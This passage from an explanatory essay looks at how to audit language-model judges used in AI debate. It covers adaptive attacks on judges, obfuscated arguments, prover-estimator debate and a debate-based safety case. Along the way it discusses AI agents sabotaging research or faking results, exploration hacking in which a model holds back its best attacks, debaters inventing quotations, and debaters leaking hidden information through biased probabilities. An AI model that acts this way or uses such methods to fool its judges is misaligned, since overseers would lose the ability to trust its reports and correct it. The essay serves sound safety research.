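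An auditor would have to plant the flaw differently in a language-model judge. The auditor could fine-tune a copy to accept wrong answers whose arguments have a particular feature, such as an appeal to an unproved result, and give the copy to attackers who don't know about the change. If the auditor can't fine-tune the judge, a program could alter its verdicts instead. The flaw should also raise the scores of arguments that come close to triggering it. If it required one exact sentence, near misses would score no higher than any other text, and a search would almost never find it.

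The mitigations should stay in place during this test, since the search has to get past them too. An easier control is to run the same search on a judge with a known weakness, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for new attack methods. For example, an auditor who trains a critic could check that it finds the preference for length that Google DeepMind's critic exploited.

Passing the control is necessary but not sufficient. The control could not have caught the attack that corrected the classifier's mistakes, because the modified classifier made none on the original images. A failed control doesn't invalidate a successful attack. Four of the improved attacks fell short of the pass mark and still broke their defences.

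### Reading an invented report

Suppose a judge reads a debate about a solution and then decides whether to accept it. In a fixed audit of 1,000 items, the judge's verdict flipped on ten, or 1%. The adaptive audit starts with 200 wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Attackers can rewrite the arguments for these solutions in fluent English. They know the judge's instructions and see its probability of accepting each version. Reviewers who don't see the verdicts confirm that every successful argument still defends a wrong answer.

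| Versions tried per question | Forecast from a 1% flip rate, independent draws | Random rewriting | Guided search | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% | 24% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 14% | 46% | 48% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 15% | 53% | 55% |

With one version per question, the adaptive audit matches the fixed one. The 1% flip rate was accurate for an adversary with a single attempt. For a developer who plans to pick the best of 100 arguments, the relevant result is in the third row, where the judge accepts a wrong solution on about a quarter of the questions.

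Random rewriting succeeds much less often than forecast, which suggests that the judge's errors cluster by question. Guided search succeeds on questions where random rewriting fails, which suggests that seeing the judge's probabilities helps the attacker. The auditor could test this by repeating the search with the probabilities hidden.

The curve for guided search is still rising at the end, where it fooled the judge on another 14 questions when the budget doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 versions. The 55% in the last column is therefore a minimum for these 200 questions, and a longer search would probably fool the judge on more of them. On similar questions, the same two searches would succeed between 48% and 62% of the time (95% Wilson interval).

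Suppose instead that guided search had levelled off at 3% after 100 versions. The meaning of that result would depend on how often the search had found the planted flaw. If it had found the flaw in 48 of 50 trials and random rewriting had found it in only five, the flat curve would be reasonable evidence that the judge had few errors of that kind. If the search had found it in only ten of 50, the curve would mostly reflect a weak search.

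The table does not cover a debater that learns a trick on one question and reuses it on the next. To measure this, the auditor would have to train an attacker against the judge and plot how its success on new questions changes with the amount of training.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search may prove little, because a different method might have worked. Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At most, evaluators can try hard to break it and fail.

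How much a failure is worth depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If p is the auditor's initial estimate that the judge has an exploitable flaw, and s is the chance that the search would find such a flaw, then

chance of a flaw after a failed search = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50% and the search finds nothing. If the search would have found 96% of flaws, the estimate falls to about 4%, but if it would have found 20%, the estimate falls only to 44%. The planted flaw can be used to estimate s only for flaws that resemble it. If the search could never find half of all possible flaws and would find 96% of the rest, s would be 48% and the estimate would fall only to 34%.

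The defence that He and colleagues propose kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is encouraging, but each attack ran on only 40 cases, and three successes in 40 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 20%. The attacks were also existing methods, and image defences have often withstood existing attacks but failed once someone designed a new one for them.

Some defences continue to withstand attempts to break them. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks generated against it during training. The version they studied kept 47% accuracy under attack. Four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues still described adversarial training and its variants as the only defences of this kind that nobody had circumvented. Repeated failures by independent attackers to break a defence are much stronger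 evidence of its robustness than one failure by its developer.

A mathematical proof of robustness would be better still, but Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. For now, developers of language-model judges have to rely on searching for successful attacks.

### Attacks that nobody could read

Another objection is that a debater trained to write normal prose would be unlikely to produce the strings that gradient search often produces, and if it did, its opponent could point them out. An audit that counts such strings might reject a judge that would work well in debate.

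This is a good reason to restrict the attacker to readable text, as long as the threat model states the restriction. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the stated limits is worth reporting but does not refute the robustness claim. An auditor can plot separate curves for readable and unrestricted text. The gradient search that flipped 70% of the harm classifier's verdicts would belong on the unrestricted curve.

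But the restriction may not make a judge look much safer. Many of the attacks that beat the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like ordinary messages. Google DeepMind's debaters also wrote readable text when they impersonated other players or invented quotations.

If the developer expects a filter or the opposing debater to catch unreadable text, the audit has to include that protection. The attackers should then search for text that gets past the filter, the opposing debater and the judge together. An opposing debater trained only against fluent arguments may fail to rebut a meaningless string, and the judge may reject its objection if it does raise one.

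## What a claim about debate safety needs from an audit

An audit of the judge can support only some of the premises in the safety argument for debate. How much it contributes depends on the argument's assumptions about the judge's errors.

### What the theory assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues argued for debate partly by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If two debaters play optimally, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes problems believed to be far too hard for the judge alone.

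One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall count is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points out which. They keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a limit of a billion, this takes about 30 halvings.

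The proof assumes a judge that carries out its checks without error. Irving and colleagues did not claim that people meet this standard. They expected that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate in practice, and they left open whether people reach that level.

The original theory also gave the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people can check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Recursive debate avoids this by splitting a claim into subclaims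 and examining only one at each stage.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recursive protocol that consults human judgement in the last round. The proof treats that judgement as the truth. If people systematically misjudge some kind of question, the theorem still holds, but the protocol leads the debaters towards the answer that follows from those mistakes. The paper leaves systematic human error to future protocols.

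### The premise that an audit supports

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show about a real system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, by a team led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. It has four main premises.

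| Premise | Evidence the sketch proposes | Would an audit of the judge support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to optimally | Proofs, signs of convergence, and evidence that the models are not holding back | No |
| Debaters who play that well are correct most of the time | A proof for the protocol and tests of human and simulated judgement | Yes, the part about judgement |
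| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training | Only if the auditor repeats it |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Only by helping to estimate the error rate |

To defend the premise about correctness, Buhl and colleagues imagine a debate that explores every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge deciding every branch. This full debate would be too large to run in practice, so the developer has to show that the trained debaters give nearly the same answers as it would, and that its answers are mostly true. In an online comment, Irving divides the problem similarly and notes that systematic human bias can make the full debate unsafe even before training is considered.

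The full debate can be trusted only if its judges are competent, which the sketch breaks down into two requirements. There must be a bound on the systematic error of human judgement compared with reality, and on that of the AI judge compared with the human judgement it simulates. An audit can test these requirements. Comparing the AI judge's verdicts with human verdicts tests only how well it simulates people, while comparing them with known answers tests the combined error. Random errors matter less because they should average out over training.

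Buhl and colleagues give three reasons why such tests might fall short. Nobody knows how small the error has to be, results in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and people may have biases that nobody has thought to test. An adaptive audit helps most with unknown biases, because its search does not need a list of biases to test.

The premise about training can also affect the audit. A model might avoid some high-scoring strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them, a behaviour known as exploration hacking. If the auditor trains the same model to attack the judge, the model might also hold back its best attacks, making the judge look more robust than it is.

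A debate can be unsafe even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win in several ways and can choose the one that also serves another aim. In their mathematical model, a debater slightly biases the probabilities it reports. Even when the bias is too small to change who wins, the information it conveys about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and an audit that scored only verdicts would not detect it.

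### When both sides can exploit the judge

A biased judge might still be good enough if both debaters can exploit the bias equally. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides so that neither is more skilled. Their persuasive skills might then cancel out, so that the better case wins.

Suppose the judge gives each side a score equal to the merit of its case plus a bonus for persuasion. The honest side wins if

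honest merit − dishonest merit > dishonest bonus − honest bonus

In the table, the honest case has a merit of 7 and the dishonest case a merit of 5.

| Persuasion bonuses | Honest score | Dishonest score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | Honest |
| 3 for each side | 10 | 8 | Honest |
| 3 for each side, plus 1 for the dishonest side's role | 10 | 9 | Honest |
| 3 for each side, plus 3 for the dishonest side's role | 10 | 11 | Dishonest |
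| 3 for each side, plus 3 for defending the falsehood | 10 | 11 | Dishonest |

Equal bonuses leave the verdict unchanged, however large they are. An unequal bonus reverses it once the inequality exceeds the two-point difference in merit.

A developer can remove an advantage that belongs to a role by running the debate a second time with the roles swapped. In the fourth row, the honest side would win the second debate 13 to 8, and its combined score would be 23 to 19. Irving and colleagues suggest this, as well as having both sides speak at once or giving the disadvantaged side extra points.

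None of these remedies would remove an advantage that comes from defending a falsehood. A dishonest debater may have one because it can choose the lie that best fits what the judge already believes, while an honest debater has to defend the truth. Lying also has a disadvantage, since the lie has to stay consistent with whatever facts the judge can check, so an audit has to measure the net advantage.

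In practice, one debate role often has an advantage over the other. Google DeepMind's critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and the solver had no matching advantage. Irving and colleagues found a smaller difference in an early experiment, where two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the players took turns revealing. When the dishonest player had to commit to one lie in advance, the honest player won 90.4% of debates when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Without that rule, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%.

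The evidence from people is harder to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, participants chose the side with the manipulative rhetoric 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every version of a story, so differences between the stories could explain some of the apparent effect of speaking order. No debate gave both sides manipulative rhetoric, so the study also can't show whether the effects would cancel.

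Bonuses that are equal on average can still cause wrong verdicts. Suppose each side's bonus in the example varies independently from debate to debate, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The honest side would win only about 64% of debates. Training would still reward honesty on average, but a developer who relied on single verdicts would be wrong in more than a third of cases.

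An audit needs to let both sides attack the judge and to report results separately for each role and for true and false answers. A flip rate measured by editing one side at a time can't show whether the two sides have equal advantages. A judge that both sides can sway equally would have a high flip rate but might still be useful for training.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Some dishonest arguments could win even with an unbiased judge. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge has no obvious way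 to tell the flawed argument from the correct one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors efficiently. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can pick a smaller number X and say it has no factors below X and none above. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, but they found similar arguments about physics harder to recognize.

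Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. A judge that checks ten steps at random, and never misjudges a step it checks, has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Padding the steps or changing their tone would not alter its verdicts, so a presentation audit could find a flip rate of zero. An adaptive audit could reveal this weakness only if the attackers could build new arguments and the auditor knew the answer to the original question.

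Prover-estimator debate aims to remove the incentive to make such arguments. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, so he does not have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a probability of 90%. Alice will probably choose a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little.

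Bob can use the same doubts against an honest argument, so the protocol guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is small. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. For an argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails, ρ is 100. The protocol may reject an argument like the second even when it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

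An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge can still choose the wrong side in a particular debate.

Buhl and colleagues describe another failure that the protocol does not prevent. A debater could give a term one meaning in one subclaim and another elsewhere. Each subclaim would be true by itself, so a judge that saw only one of them would find no error.

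### Four claims of increasing strength

A developer could use an audit to support any of four claims about a judge.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The judge ignores these edits on these texts | A fixed audit with known answers and checked edits |
| It withstands a stated attacker at a stated budget inside the full protocol | An adaptive audit that includes the opponent, the order of turns and any word limits |
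| It stayed accurate through one training run | Error rates throughout the run, on questions with known answers that were kept out of training |
| It will stay accurate against stronger future debaters | Results from debaters of increasing strength and a good reason to expect the pattern to continue |

A judge that ignores a fixed list of edits may still fail against an attacker, who can look for errors outside the list. The digit experiment is an early example. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. Its average error rate therefore did not predict where a dishonest player would win.

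A poor fixed result doesn't prove that the judge will fail in debate either. The same judge identified only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9% of the debates it judged, even though the dishonest player had full access to the judge and could try all nine wrong digits. However, neither player could lie about the pixels. That restriction helps the judge considerably, and real debates may not have it.

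An opponent may also weaken a persuasive device by pointing it out. In Liu and colleagues' study, only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the manipulative rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants, though the difference may arise because they were more careful readers. An audit can measure how much an opponent helps only if it includes one.

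A judge that withstands an attack inside the protocol may still become less accurate during training. An audit usually has a smaller budget than a training run, and its attacker may start over on each question. The debaters also change during training, as Google DeepMind's critic did when it stopped conceding, so the developer has to measure the judge's accuracy throughout the run.

A good training run cannot replace the attack on the judge, because the debaters may have missed an exploit that a determined attacker would find. One run is also weak evidence about the next, even with the same models and settings. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95% after one successful run and about 26% after ten successes in ten independent runs.

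Even ten successes would not give a limit for stronger debaters, because they are a different population. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The judge could therefore miss a larger share of errors even if the overall error rate fell. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods worked. It finds that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

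Theory can partly address debaters stronger than those an audit tests. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument it can fully defend has a guaranteed expected reward against an estimator of any strength. But the guarantee assumes the judge is accurate. A developer could also train debaters of several strengths against the same judge and check whether its accuracy declines as they get stronger. Finding no decline would be only weak evidence about still stronger debaters, because a new ability could make a new kind of attack possible.

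### Continued checks and limits on harm

The developer does not have to predict the judge's accuracy indefinitely if it can detect a decline before much harm occurs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for neglecting this kind of monitoring. Established safety-critical industries use a safety case to manage risks throughout a system's life, while AI safety cases have mostly been used to justify a system after it is developed.

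Buhl and colleagues' sketch does include continued training. The developer uses debates to evaluate every answer and action while the system is in use, and regularly retrains the model on the results. Before using a research paper the agent wrote, the developer also holds several debates about it and requires the paper to pass all of them.

Repeated debates remove random errors much better than systematic ones. If the judge accepts a false paper 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the paper has a 0.1% chance of passing three debates. But if the paper exploits a weakness that always fools the judge, it will pass all three. Continued training has the same limit, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts. So the developer also needs independent checks, such as known-answer questions that the debaters can't distinguish from ordinary work.

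The sketch limits the possible harm by using the system only where a few bad decisions can do little damage. It suggests a bound on total losses over T decisions that grows in proportion to

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here, ρ is the greatest loss from a single decision (not the stability measure above), k is the delay before retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after successful debate training. Retraining more often shrinks only the first term. The second term includes losses from the judge's systematic errors and grows with every decision. If k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, and we ignore constants, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, and the second is larger after that.

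The acceptable error rate depends on how many bad actions a disaster would take. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions before the developer resets it, and sabotage requires at least five bad ones. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate gives a 5% chance of at least five bad actions, while a 3% rate gives a 72% chance. An auditor would need to check about 300 actions and find no errors to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

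A system that deliberately chose when to misbehave would not make independent errors, so the real risk could be higher. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They also warn that copies of the agent might coordinate despite the resets, and that a system improving during use might need fewer bad actions.

If one bad action could cause a disaster, retraining afterwards would come too late. The sketch does not cover such high-stakes uses, and Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably fall into this category. Even for low-stakes research, they judge the argument "not strong with current techniques". One extension they suggest is to debate several candidate actions before the system takes any. This could catch a dangerous action before it causes harm, but only if the judge recognizes the danger.
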